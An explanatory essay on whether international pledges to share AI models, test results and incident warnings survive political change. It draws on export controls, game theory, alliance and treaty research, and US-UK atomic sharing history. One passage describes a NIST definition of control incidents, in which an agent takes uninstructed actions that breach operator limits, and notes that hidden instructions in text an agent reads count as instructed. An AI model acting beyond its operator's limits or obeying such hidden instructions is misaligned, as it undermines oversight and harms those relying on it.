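# Do international promises to share AI technology and safety information last?

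## What is promised, and what counts as keeping the promise

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (carried by NDTV Profit).

Governments and AI developers often promise one another access to advanced models, safety test results, or warnings when something goes wrong. A sharing pledge is a promise by a state or company to give another access to technology or technical information. A pledge is durable if the sharing continues after the conditions in which the parties agreed to it have changed. States made such pledges long before AI, about atomic weapons, missile defences and reactor fuel. Some have lasted for decades, and others failed within a few years.

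The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of two government bodies that come up constantly in the AI cases. Founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, it tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It has over a hundred technical staff, according to Narayan (2026) in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Developers give AISI models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI cannot legally force a company to hand one over, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The American developer Anthropic still voluntarily gave it Mythos, a model announced in April 2026 but kept from the public because of its skill at finding flaws in computer networks. AISI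 was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The department later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the non-profit SSTI. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact within the US government. Like AISI, it works through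 voluntary agreements. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026).

### What changes hands

How badly a broken pledge hurts the receiver depends on what the receiver already has, and this varies a good deal with what states and companies share.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model on their own computers, retrain it for other purposes and remove its safeguards without asking the developer. A contract may require the receiver to delete its copy, but the developer cannot be sure that no other copy exists, so in practice nobody can take weights back. This makes their owners cautious. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute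 Chatham House, that China cannot accept verification arrangements (methods by which one party checks that another is keeping its promises) if these give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. A developer can still withhold its next model from the receiver, which matters because models become outdated within months.

Most users never hold a model's weights. They send queries to the developer's computers, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer can refuse further queries at any time, by choice or because its government orders it to. An opinion article, Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, calls this a jurisdictional risk, meaning that even a willing supplier may have to withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to the customer's country. Cutting off use does not recover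 everything the developer gave away, because a user who has stored enough answers can attempt distillation, which means training another model on those answers to copy the first model's abilities.

Pre-release access is permission for an outside body to test a model before the developer releases it. The developer can withdraw this access as easily as ordinary use, and a delay of a few weeks can remove most of its value even if nobody formally refuses it. A tester who finds a dangerous ability before release gives the developer a chance to fix it or hold the model back. The same finding a month later may be good science, but it comes too late for the developer to act before release.

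"Access" is also vague. A tester may get the model as the public will see it, a version without some of the safeguards, or a view of its internal workings. According to National Law Review, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. A developer could therefore satisfy a bare promise of access to "the model" by providing either version, though a tester looking for dangerous abilities would learn much less from Fable 5. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts to develop an Access–Risk Matrix for outside evaluation of models (RUSI, 2026). If a pledge specified a level of access on a scale like this, developers would find it harder to provide less later while still technically complying, but the pledge would also be harder to agree on.

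Test results and safety methods are knowledge, so they cannot be taken back from a government that has received them. A test result describes one version of one model, so it dates faster than a method for running tests, which may stay useful for years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use AISI's Inspect, a freely available software framework for evaluating models. These users would keep the code if AISI stopped maintaining it. Expert help is less secure. In a statement on 30 November 2026, published by 10 Downing Street as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries. Foreign officials will keep any technique they learn from AISI's staff, but the visits and advice will last only as long as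 the British government chooses to pay for them.

An incident notification is a warning to another government that an AI system has caused, or may cause, serious harm. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings. Because a promise to notify covers only future incidents, a government can abandon it without any visible act. The other government cannot tell from a month without warnings whether nothing happened or incidents went unreported. Whether the promise has been kept also depends on what counts as an incident. In October 2026 NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definitions. A control incident occurs when an agent takes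 significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near-miss is an event that fell short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an attacker hides instructions in the text an agent reads, the resulting actions count as instructed, so they are not in themselves a control incident. If one government adopted this definition for its warnings and another counted every harmful act by an agent, they could disagree in good faith about whether a warning had been due.

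### The legal forms

Governments and companies can make a pledge in several legal forms. The table ranks these forms roughly from weakest to strongest by what a disappointed party can do about a breach. Where practice differs between countries, the table follows American rules.

| Form | Who makes it | What it creates | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Heads of government or ministers | A public statement of aims, with no legal duty | The signatories stop acting on it |
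| Memorandum of understanding | Governments, ministries or agencies | A written statement of intent, usually not legally binding | Either side stops, often after giving notice |
| Executive agreement | The US president, without the Senate's consent to a treaty | A duty under international law | A president withdraws, or Congress legislates against it |
| Treaty | The US president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present | A duty under international law | A party withdraws, usually on the notice that the treaty requires |
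| Domestic statute | A legislature | A duty on officials or companies that the country's own courts enforce | The legislature amends or repeals it |
| Commercial contract | Companies, or a company and a public body | A duty to the other party, who can sue for breach | The term runs out, a party terminates, or the law forbids performance |

Most AI pledges between states are in the top two rows. The November 2023 Bletchley Park summit produced a political declaration, and the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on technology in September 2025. An executive order, unlike an executive agreement, is a president's instruction to his own government and contains no promise to anyone abroad. It can still affect what is left to share. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a June 2026 order that provides for the US government to receive a voluntary preview of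 certain advanced models before any other "trusted partner".

The bottom two rows of the table need some qualification. A statute is strong inside the country that passes it, but a foreign government has no vote on its repeal and often no standing to enforce it. If Parliament gave AISI the power to demand models, British law might require a company operating in Britain to share a model that an American order forbade it to share. The contract's place in the bottom row is also debatable. A contract gives the receiver a claim in its own name, often for money, which no declaration does. But both parties have to obey the law, and a government order generally excuses the supplier from performing.

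### Export controls

Export controls let a government forbid or license the transfer of technology to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers the controls on most commercial technology. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use. When an exporter applies for a licence, the department may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The controls generally exclude information that its owner has already published, which is one reason openly released model weights are hard to regulate after their release.

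Sending a file abroad is an export even though nothing is physically shipped, and a conversation may be one too. If controlled technology is released to a foreign national inside the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. An American laboratory may therefore need a licence before an engineer from abroad can work on a controlled project there.

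On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review calls this the first known use of export control powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The directive applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. It also covered the use of a model, whereas export controls have traditionally covered the transfer of equipment, software or know-how. Use is difficult to separate by nationality, since a company may have built a model into its internal tools and a foreign employee may use it without knowing. Anthropic did not try to separate users and disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

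A pledge to share technology does not license its transfer. A minister can sign a memorandum in good faith, and the licensing authority can later refuse the transfer without breaking any rule, because the memorandum usually has no legal force and export controls do.

### Promising what one does not own

A government that makes a promise about AI usually does not own the technology or information involved, whereas the American government owned the bombs, the plants and the secrets when its presidents made promises about the atomic bomb. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private companies, more than states, now control access to the most advanced models and hold most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail.

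A government can therefore promise only a few things by itself. It can share its own methods, staff and, as far as its agreements with developers allow, test results. It can also promise not to stop a company from sharing with an ally. For anything more, it can only promise to try to persuade companies, unless it first gains the power to compel them. In May 2026, for example, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI would evaluate models before release. Because these agreements are voluntary, a US promise to share the results with the UK would depend on the companies continuing to cooperate.

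Governments have much firmer power to stop a company from sharing a model than to make it share one. They can often stop it through a licensing decision or merely by asking, as the White House did in September 2026 when it asked developers to hold new models back from British testers. A pledge about AI can therefore fail because of either the company or its home government, since the consent of one does not bind the other.

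### Four ways of falling short

Pledges can fail in four ways, which call for different evidence.

A pledge counts as never carried out if its deadline passes and the promiser has shared nothing. This is easy to establish when the pledge specifies what will be shared and by when, but nearly impossible when the pledge is only to deepen cooperation, because it has no deadline.

A pledge is suspended when sharing stops and later resumes, or when the promiser stops it and says it will resume. The customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 eventually got it back. Ordinary users lose roughly the time the suspension lasts. Pre-release testers may lose their chance entirely, because if a model is released to the public during the suspension, they can no longer test it before release, even if they get early access to the next one.

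Sharing is reduced in substance when the arrangement formally continues but less is shared. Testers may get the model later or with more safeguards in place, or reports may leave out useful information. This is the hardest outcome for outsiders to detect because meetings continue and nobody announces a change. CAISI is a partial example. It still has agreements with developers, but it has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. As far as the public record shows, nobody had promised those reports to another state, so the case illustrates how sharing could decline under a pledge but doesn't prove that this has happened.

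A promiser repudiates a pledge when it refuses to be bound by it any longer, either by saying so or by acting in a way that is clearly incompatible with it. Repudiation can be hard to tell from suspension at the time. A promiser that stops sharing "pending review" may not itself know whether it is suspending the pledge or repudiating it.

Secrecy complicates all four. Narayan said in October 2026 that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but named only one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a September letter in which AISI wrote that it maintained long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers. Neither statement specifies which models the arrangements cover, so a reader cannot tell whether leaving a model out of testing would break the promise or whether the promise never covered it.

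### Four pressures

Continued sharing is weak evidence that a promise will last if the promiser's situation has not changed. Four kinds of change that test a promise recur in the historical and recent cases.

A new government may value an inherited pledge less than its predecessor did, distrust the people who ran the arrangement, or not know what was agreed. When NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, it said that CAISI's earlier partnerships with developers had been renegotiated to reflect the current commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Changes of leadership inside a company can have a similar effect.

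A leak happens when shared material reaches someone the sharer did not want to have it, through espionage, theft or carelessness. It gives the sharer a reason to doubt that the receiver can keep everything else safe. The fear of a leak may be enough to end sharing, even if the receiver has lost nothing.

Domestic politics means pressure from inside the promising country while the same government stays in office. The pressure can come from a legislature that wants to keep the technology at home, an agency that guards its secrets, an industry that does not want rivals to learn its methods, or voters alarmed by an accident. The leader who made the promise may still want to keep it but be unable to.

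A change in relative advantage is a shift in who is ahead. Two parties at about the same level both gain from an exchange. If one pulls ahead, it has less to learn and more to give up, and it may also have grown strong enough to ignore the other's complaints. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that others doubt a promise because the promiser will later have both the power and a reason to break it. A receiver can foresee this pressure more easily than the other three, so it can do harm before any promise is broken, by leading a government to turn down an offer it does not believe will last.

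In real cases the pressures overlap. A spy scandal may strengthen legislators who already disliked sharing, and fear of losing a lead may decide an election. Timing helps to separate the pressures. If sharing had already dwindled before a new government took office, the change of government is a poor explanation. The kind of information withheld is also a clue. A promiser worried about leaks has reason to withhold weights and methods but still send warnings of accidents, while one that has turned against its partner altogether has little reason to send anything.

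## How incentives, new leaders and legal form affect survival

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the American political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard account of the commitment problem. War is costly, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One reason is that governments hide their strength or intentions, but he argued that bargaining can fail even when neither side hides anything. A state that is growing stronger than its neighbour would willingly promise not to exploit its strength later, since the promise might save it from an attack now. But no authority above the two states can hold it to that promise, so the neighbour may decide to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

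The rising state may be entirely sincere. Its neighbour's worry is about the position a later government will be in.

Fearon also looked at bargains over things that bring power, such as land from which an army could attack. A state that gives up such land in return for a promise becomes less able to enforce the promise. Sharing technology often creates the same problem. A laboratory that teaches a foreign partner a better training method makes that partner a stronger competitor, which may then have less reason to share anything in return.

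### A repeated game

Fearon's argument explains why a promise might fail, but not how strong the temptation to break it has to be. A simple repeated game with made-up numbers gives a rough illustration.

Two states decide each year whether to share their technical results. If both share, each gains c. A state that withholds while the other shares gains a larger amount, d, because it learns what its partner knows and gives up nothing. The partner then stops sharing for good, and both get 0 after that.

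Two other quantities matter. The first is the discount factor δ, which measures how much a government values next year's benefits compared with this year's. If δ is 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 today. The second is h, the chance that a successor takes office in a given year and ends the arrangement for good, whatever the partner has done.

A government that keeps sharing gets c this year. It gets c again next year if no such successor has arrived, which has a probability of 1 − h, so next year's sharing is worth δ(1 − h)c today. The year after that is worth δ²(1 − h)²c, and so on. The whole series adds up to:

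c / (1 − δ(1 − h))

A government that withholds gets d now and nothing afterwards. It does at least as well by sharing if:

c / (1 − δ(1 − h)) ≥ d

Rearranging this gives the condition for sharing to hold:

δ(1 − h) ≥ 1 − c/d

The left side is the weight the government puts on next year, reduced by the chance that the arrangement will have ended by then. The right side grows with the temptation to withhold.

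Suppose δ is 0.9 and c is 3. If d is 5, the right side is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4, and sharing holds as long as h is no more than about 56%. The arrangement can survive very unstable politics because withholding is worth less than two years of cooperation. If withholding gives a decisive lead and d is 20, the right side rises to 0.85, and sharing fails once h passes about 6%.

| Gain from withholding once (d) | Highest yearly h at which sharing holds | The same risk over a four-year term |
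|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 96% |
| 10 | 22% | 63% |
| 20 | 6% | 20% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% |

If d is 20, sharing fails when there is much more than a one-in-five chance that someone will end the arrangement within a four-year term. Many opposition parties have a better chance than that of winning the next election, though not all of them would end an inherited agreement. If d is above 30, sharing fails even if no successor would end the agreement.

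The risk of a hostile successor can also break a pledge while the leaders who made it are still in office. A government that expects the arrangement to end soon has less to lose by withholding today, just as an impatient government does. Both states have to prefer sharing for the arrangement to last, so its stability depends on the side with more to gain from withholding.

Among other simplifications, the game assumes that both governments know c and d, but nobody can say with confidence whether a six-month lead in AI would be decisive or barely matter. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states that race to field a dangerous military technology and may be unsure of one another's capabilities. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Their model is about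 safety in a race, not sharing, but d would also be higher when a small lead matters that much.

The game also assumes that each side immediately notices when the other withholds. If a state can instead withhold for two years before its partner finds out, it collects d twice. With d at 5, the highest tolerable h then falls from 56% to about 30%. Delayed detection matters most for promises whose breach is hard to see, such as promises to notify partners of incidents.

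Real governments also contain factions, so a science ministry and an intelligence agency may disagree about the size of c and d. AI agreements also involve companies. A developer that gives its models to foreign testers bears most of the burden of sharing, while much of the benefit goes to governments. Partners are also usually unequal, although the game treats them as equal. The more advanced partner has a smaller c and may need some other benefit to keep sharing.

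### Evidence from military alliances

Military alliances provide a long record of promises that states kept, changed or broke. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, an earlier version of their 2007 article *Terminating Alliances*, Leeds and Savun (2006) followed 304 alliances between pairs of states, signed between 1816 and 1989, through the end of 2001. Of these, 105 ended in violation, meaning that a member broke a major provision or pulled out early. In another 75, the members negotiated different obligations. A further 47 ran to their scheduled end, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The other 44 were still in force in 2001 or had given way to a new alliance with the same main obligations.

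Leeds and Savun used competing-risks analysis, which estimates the risk of each kind of ending separately. For every year of an alliance, they compared the members' situation with what it was when they signed. They reasoned that governments sign only alliances they consider worthwhile, so something must usually change before they want to leave.

The risk that an alliance would end early, through violation or renegotiation, was 88% higher when either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10% since signing. The effect covered both gains and losses of power. A change in either member's domestic political institutions raised the risk by 53%. These increases are relative, so if an alliance had a 4% chance of ending early in a given year, a change in institutions would raise that to about 6%.

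Two other results are shakier. A fall in the outside threat to a member raised the risk by 62%, but the result lost statistical significance when Leeds and Savun changed how large a fall had to be to count. A new alliance with an outside state raised the risk by 226%, but Leeds and Savun thought this figure was probably misleading, because some governments look for new partners after they have decided to leave the old alliance.

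The risk of violation specifically was 55% lower when the members were democracies and 59% lower when a major power had allied with a minor one. It was also 62% lower when the agreement covered non-military matters, such as economic cooperation, since a government that broke the military promise could lose the other benefits too. In the repeated game, linking issues raises c. With d still at 20, doubling c from 3 to 6 raises the highest tolerable h from about 6% to 22%. A pledge to share test results might therefore last longer in an agreement that also covers, say, chips or energy, but a quarrel over chips could then put the sharing at risk.

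Alliances that required more military coordination in peacetime were more likely to end in violation. Leeds and Savun had predicted the opposite, because joint commands and bases are expensive to replace. They had no clear explanation, but suggested that some partners may fall out over the coordination before it is fully working. Joint teams and working groups may likewise do less to protect a sharing pledge than their organisers hope.

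### New leaders

The measure of domestic change in these figures covers shifts in how a country makes policy, such as a move from dictatorship to democracy, but not ordinary elections. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined leadership change more directly by identifying when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. In bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001, non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance early after such a change, but democracies were not.

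This is fairly encouraging for a pledge between countries such as Britain and the United States, where power regularly passes between parties with different supporters. But the reasons democracies keep alliances may not apply to the average AI pledge. Leeds and Savun mention slow, heavily constrained policymaking, respect for law, and voters who can punish a leader for breaking an agreement. A memorandum between two agencies has little of this protection, because a new minister can let it lapse without asking the legislature and few voters will have heard of it.

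Whether promises survive a change of government, even a revolution, can depend more on the new government's interests and how it sees the promises it inherits than on how completely it replaces the old government. The Soviet government renounced all of Russia's alliances in 1917, whereas the Russian government that succeeded the Soviet Union in 1991 promised to continue all Soviet international agreements.

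Research on international organisations also suggests caution in blaming withdrawals on domestic politics. *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, examined about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found that nationalism at home was not the main driver. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, when they had lost influence, or when other states had already left. A new government may announce a withdrawal that these changes had been making more likely for years.

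### How far the alliance evidence carries over

Most alliance promises require action only in a crisis or war, so a government can remain a member in good standing for decades without doing much. A government that has promised to share technology has to keep delivering it, often every few months, and officials or companies can object to each delivery. This is a reason to expect sharing pledges to fail more often than alliances.

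We can also learn little from the data about sharing that continues in name while its content shrinks. Leeds and Savun count an alliance as continuing if its members confirm that it is still in force, even after an apparent violation. Kenya took no active part in the 1977–78 war between Somalia and Ethiopia, despite its defence pact with Ethiopia, but the two governments reaffirmed the pact afterwards, so it counts as unbroken. By the same rule, a testing agreement under which developers handed over their models later each year would count as continuing until somebody cancelled it.

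The stakes may also differ, because a state that receives a partner's best AI methods and then stops sharing its own might gain a lasting advantage over that partner, while few states gain one by abandoning an ally. The sizes of the effects are therefore a poor guide to AI. The direction of some of them is a better guide, because the reasoning behind them doesn't depend on armies. Shifts in relative power change what an agreement is worth to each side, and linked benefits give each side more to lose by breaking it.

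### Does a treaty last longer because it is a treaty?

If legal form makes promises last, governments that want durable sharing should put their pledges into treaties. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019) found that American treaties are more durable than congressional-executive agreements, which need only simple majorities in both houses of Congress and which Congress usually authorises in advance through a general statute. In an earlier working paper, Nyarko used survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long things last, to examine all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements that appeared in *Treaties in Force*, the official American list, between 1982 and 2012. He treated an agreement as having ended when it left the list. Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after he controlled for other influences on durability.

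Nyarko's explanation is that winning Senate approval takes a lot of political effort. A president who makes that effort shows foreign governments that he is serious about the promise, so they can trust it more.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. An agreement that expires on schedule has not failed. The United States signed four successive agreements to supply farm goods to Taiwan over roughly a decade, changing the goods and amounts each time. Each would look short-lived in Nyarko's data, although the cooperation continued. Among the 76 agreements in Koremenos's random sample that involved the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain conditions and to have a fixed term. So treaties may last longer partly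 because governments use them for matters that change slowly.

Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, doubts that time on the list measures reliability at all. An agreement may leave the list because the other country withdrew, or because both sides replaced it with a better one. Others stay on the list long after everyone has forgotten them. Leeds and Savun found a similar problem with alliances, because those that served their purpose and expired on schedule had the shortest average life. A promise to share warnings during a two-year research project could be completely reliable and still look fragile by Nyarko's measure.

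Even if Nyarko's result is right, it may reflect selection, because on his own account presidents who are more committed to a promise choose the more demanding form. If so, persuading a reluctant president to use a treaty would not make him more committed. It would be useful to look at agreements whose form did not depend on the president's commitment, and Swaine describes something close to this. The Senate, rather than the president or the foreign partner, has sometimes insisted on a treaty, as it did with the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. But Swaine also thinks that senators may insist on treaties for the agreements with the largest benefits or costs, which could last longer for that reason alone.

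The alliance data offer a more direct test, because they distinguish broken agreements from expired ones. About three-quarters of the alliances in Leeds and Savun's sample were formally ratified treaties, and the others were based on less formal documents, such as executive agreements and exchanges of notes. Leeds and Savun expected governments to violate the treaties less often, but found no difference. Governments were less likely to renegotiate treaties, however, so the treaty form seems to have made agreements harder to adjust but no harder to break.

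Legal form could still matter. If breaking a treaty reduced a government's payoff in the repeated game by 5, through lost reputation or trouble at home, the net gain from withholding would fall from 20 to 15. The highest tolerable h would then rise from about 6% to 11%. This improvement would not save an arrangement if the opposition had promised to end it and was likely to win the election. A treaty might also lower h if it made leaving harder for a successor. At the least, Senate debate makes a promise known to the legislators who could later undo it, whereas the Quebec Agreement of 1943 on atomic research was secret.

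A fixed term may suit AI better than an open-ended promise. Leeds and Savun found that the risk of an alliance ending in renegotiation was 168% higher when the treaty set a term or conditions for ending it. Koremenos gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas. Latin American producers such as Brazil wanted to lock in their large shares, while fast-growing African producers wanted room to expand. They could agree because the quotas would last only a few years, and members changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Two AI powers whose relative positions are changing have a similar problem, and might find it easier to promise to share for two years than for twenty.

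In a repeated game, if both sides know which year will be the last, neither has any future cooperation to lose in that year, so both withhold what they promised to share. Expecting this, they have no reason to share in the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so they never share at all. A fixed term works only if the parties think they will probably renew it.

### Sharing in return for restraint

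In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a technology race in which the winner keeps most of the rewards while everyone bears the risks. The rivals can sometimes make a pact in which the one that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Under the nuclear bargain, states similarly give up the bomb in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. In AI, a country might agree not to build the most powerful systems in exchange for medical or scientific models.

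No court can punish a breach, so the pact has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because breaking it would leave that side worse off. The leader can stop sharing new discoveries if the other side breaks its word, and the other side can return to the race if the leader stops sharing. Ongoing sharing suits technology better than a single large transfer because the receiver always has later discoveries to lose.

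Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being first are high, such pacts can prevent a race between two rivals only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A plausible reason is that a distant laggard poses too little threat for the leader to share discoveries in return for its restraint, while a close one has too good a chance of winning to accept the offer. If so, a pact could undermine itself by helping the laggard catch up. Even discoveries from a different field may do this, since better general computing or engineering skills are useful in the forbidden field too. The leader would have to choose discoveries that are valuable enough to keep its rival in the pact but of little use for the technology the rival has given up.

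Each side must also be able to check on the other. The laggard can easily see whether discoveries are arriving, but not whether the leader is withholding the best ones. The leader has the harder task of confirming that nobody on the other side is secretly pursuing the forbidden technology, and its willingness to share depends on what it finds. A change of government also affects the two sides differently. If the leading state's new government stops sharing, the laggard keeps what it has learned but has lost time in the race. A new government in the lagging state could resume the race with the benefit of the leader's discoveries, and a leader that fears this will withhold its most useful discoveries from the start.

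## How Congress ended atomic sharing with Britain, and how it returned

The United States promised to share atomic information with Britain in 1943, 1944 and 1945. By the start of 1947, an American official who kept those promises would have been breaking the law, with a maximum penalty of death. The two governments agreed to share again in 1958, and that agreement is still in force. By then, what each country had to offer had changed, and so had who in Washington knew about the promises.

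### Britain loses its lead

Britain offered the United States a full exchange of technical information in July 1940, and the American cabinet endorsed the idea. British scientists who visited the United States soon afterwards found that American atomic work was behind their own, so most of the information went from Britain to the United States. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years, but the American official who received its papers locked them in a safe.

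Roosevelt suggested in October 1941 that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill did not reply until December. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep secrets, although a British spy, John Cairncross, gave the committee's report to the Soviet Union. The two programmes stayed separate.

After Pearl Harbor, the American project had more money than Britain could match, and by the summer of 1942 it was ahead. Britain now faced the commitment problem as the weaker side. That July, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and would soon gain it nothing in a merger.

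In Washington, Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research, and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, had already reached the same conclusion. In October 1942 they persuaded Roosevelt that the United States should build the bomb alone, although it had agreed with Britain to exchange scientific information without restriction. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the United States was doing ninety per cent of the work and should share no more than it had to.

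Conant set out the case in a letter to Bush that December, which the history blog Restricted Data reproduces in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012). He treated the matter as purely practical. He also thought the two countries could hardly exchange all their science while restricting exchanges about development, because the line between science and development was blurred and the same people often did both.

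Roosevelt agreed that month to give Britain only what it could use during the war. American scientists stopped sharing information on bomb design, plutonium, heavy water and one of the main methods of separating uranium. Britain retaliated by sending no more scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. In February, Churchill complained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943) that the War Department still wanted to hear about British experiments while refusing to describe its own. British officials worked out what building their own bomb would require, including about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and decided to seek American cooperation again first.

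### Two secret promises

A telegram in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943) records that Roosevelt promised Churchill in May 1943 that the exchange would resume, on the understanding that the weapon would be available for use in the current war. Roosevelt did not tell Bush, even when they met on 24 June, so nothing happened for weeks. Harry Hopkins, the president's closest adviser, eventually reminded Roosevelt that he had made a firm commitment and would have to honour it. Roosevelt wrote to Bush on 20 July, but Bush was in London and did not see the letter for ten days. He and Stimson therefore negotiated with Churchill there without knowing that the president had already decided.

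Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. In the text, which Atomic Archive publishes as *Quebec Agreement* (1943), each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent. Britain agreed that the US president would set the terms for any post-war industrial benefits. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work.

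The promise to share information had three levels. Members of the committee and their immediate technical advisers would exchange everything. Scientists working on the same part of the problem would exchange their research fully. The two sides would share information about the design and operation of large plants only if the committee approved it as necessary or desirable for finishing the project as early as possible. Britain would need that information if it wanted to make its own bombs. These levels roughly separated research from development, which Conant had thought nobody could do.

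American officials had made sure that nothing in the draft contradicted their existing policy. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, then used the vaguer passages of the text to confine British scientists to separate areas of the work. Several leading British physicists reached America on the day of the signing, waited two weeks without being able to talk to their American counterparts, and went home. The detailed rules took until December to settle.

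After the agreement, British scientists worked at several American sites, and four of them led groups at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed and built. But a joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal got no information about the chemistry of plutonium. Britain had also secretly agreed to share reactor information with France after the war in return for the use of French patents. When the Americans found out in 1944, they objected that this broke the agreement's clause on third parties, and Britain went back on its promise to France.

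The Quebec text contains almost nothing about what would happen after the war, which mattered a good deal to Churchill. OSTI's *International Control*, a history by the US Energy Department, describes his hope that an Anglo-American monopoly would secure the peace as well as win the war. In September 1944 he and Roosevelt signed a short aide-mémoire, a written record of their discussion, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. It provided that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after the defeat of Japan until both governments agreed to end it. The version in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* also calls for ensuring that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

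On paper, no wartime agreement between the two countries was harder to escape than the aide-mémoire, because neither could end it alone. But Hopkins and Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief military aide, were the only American advisers who knew about it, and Leahy's memory of it was muddled. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when a British representative mentioned the aide-mémoire in June, the Americans could not find their copy. Churchill's covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, came with a photograph of the British copy, which a trusted officer had flown out. The American copy turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Someone had apparently thought that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the atomic project, referred to boiler tubes or naval guns.

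The lost paper does little to explain why sharing ended. Stimson had the photograph in July 1945, more than a year before Congress outlawed sharing. Groves questioned whether the document was genuine, but the administration at least knew that Britain believed it had a promise.

Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when it was signed, and its committee responsible for atomic energy first heard of it in May 1947. A Soviet agent, Ursula Kuczynski, had reported details to Moscow on 4 September 1943, sixteen days after the signing. Churchill sent a copy to the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, on the day he signed (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). The two governments also classed the agreement differently. UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) lists it as a bilateral treaty, while in American terms it was an executive agreement that the Senate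 had never seen.

### Truman and Attlee

By the end of July 1945, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee had replaced the two signatories, Roosevelt and Churchill. That November, Truman and Attlee met Mackenzie King in Washington and issued a public declaration, mainly about international control and the peaceful use of atomic energy (Truman Library, 1945).

The three leaders also signed a private memorandum on 16 November, saying that they wanted "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Groves and Anderson signed a longer paper that limited that phrase to basic scientific research and replaced Britain's right of consent over the use of the bomb with a right to prior consultation. According to minutes published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the new secretary of war, Robert Patterson, said there had been no time to draft a formal replacement for the Quebec Agreement.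 He called the longer paper a preliminary working document.

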